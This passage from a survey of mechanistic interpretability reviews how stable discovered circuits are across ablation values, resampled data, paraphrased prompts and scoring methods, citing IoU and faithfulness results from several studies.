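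Scoring the 20 IOI circuits by KL divergence and on sentences built differently from the training prompts would show how many are real alternatives. Some variation would probably remain, since Edge Pruning's IoU fell as low as 0.34 with the full-distribution loss. Méloux and colleagues also found multiple explanations in tiny networks even when they tested intermediate values.

The ablation value also affects stability. Chen and colleagues ran ACDC several times, changing only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. With counterfactual ablation, the circuits averaged 353 edges, and 174 of the 608 edges used by any circuit were in all of them. With zero ablation, the circuits averaged 2,195 edges, and only 302 of the 6,951 edges used by any circuit were in all of them. All their DiscoGP results use zero ablation, so other ablation values might give more consistent circuits.

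### New data and new wording

A search can also return a different circuit when it runs on different examples. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) measured this for attribution patching with averaged slopes in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They either paraphrased the prompts or used bootstrap resampling, which draws a new dataset from the original examples with replacement. Resampling gave circuits that were less stable and matched the full model less closely, with an average circuit error of 0.44, compared with 0.15 for paraphrasing. Larger models had less stable circuits.

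Part of this variation comes from the scoring method. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out that averaging the slopes treats an activation as if it changed by the same amount at each of the K steps between the two inputs. They instead multiply each slope by the change that actually occurs at that step:

score = Σ_k (∂M/∂a)_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k),

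where M is the task metric. Suppose an activation rises by 1, all in the first of five steps, where the slope is 3, and the slope is zero afterwards. The new score is 3, which is the real effect, while the average-slope score is 0.6. Wu and colleagues drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 and compared the resulting circuits. Their scores gave overlaps at least as high as the older method's, with similar faithfulness.

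Other searches are much more stable. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports IoUs of 0.8 to 1.0 for circuits that distinguish living from non-living things, across three seeds with different subsets of the data. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a mean IoU of 0.973 across 40 seeds and 100 image categories. Each of those runs used 1,000 random deletion masks, so some of the randomness would average out before the circuits were compared.

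IoU can also exaggerate a small change, because an edge that falls just below the cut-off counts as absent. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) avoids the cut-off by comparing how two searches rank the edges. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), which builds circuits from autoencoder features in Gemma-2-2B, resampling the examples gave edge IoUs of 0.77 for toxic text and 0.58 for sycophancy. Yet the steering vectors, which are computed from those circuits and used to change the model's behaviour, had cosine similarities of 0.90 and 0.97. These vectors average over many features, so they can stay almost the same when individual edges change.

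Different wording can have a larger effect than different examples. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between them. Paraphrasing had a much smaller effect in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, where the average IoU was 0.80. One likely reason is that circuits found from a whole dataset average over many prompts, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts.

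Wu and colleagues also tested the sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, to see whether having fewer weights forced a model to reuse one circuit for every template. Overlap between templates did increase with sparsity, but so did overlap between unrelated tasks, so the models may have been using the same few parts for more purposes. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can express a task in unlimited ways. They suggest defining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit, though researchers do not yet have a principled way to find such a set.

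*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices researchers make, including the search objective, ablation value, metric, circuit size and prompt wording, using only options from published work. At a fixed size, the circuits had an instability of 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits. The search therefore found some real structure, but varying reasonable choices still produced more than half the instability of random circuits. This result comes from one model and one task.
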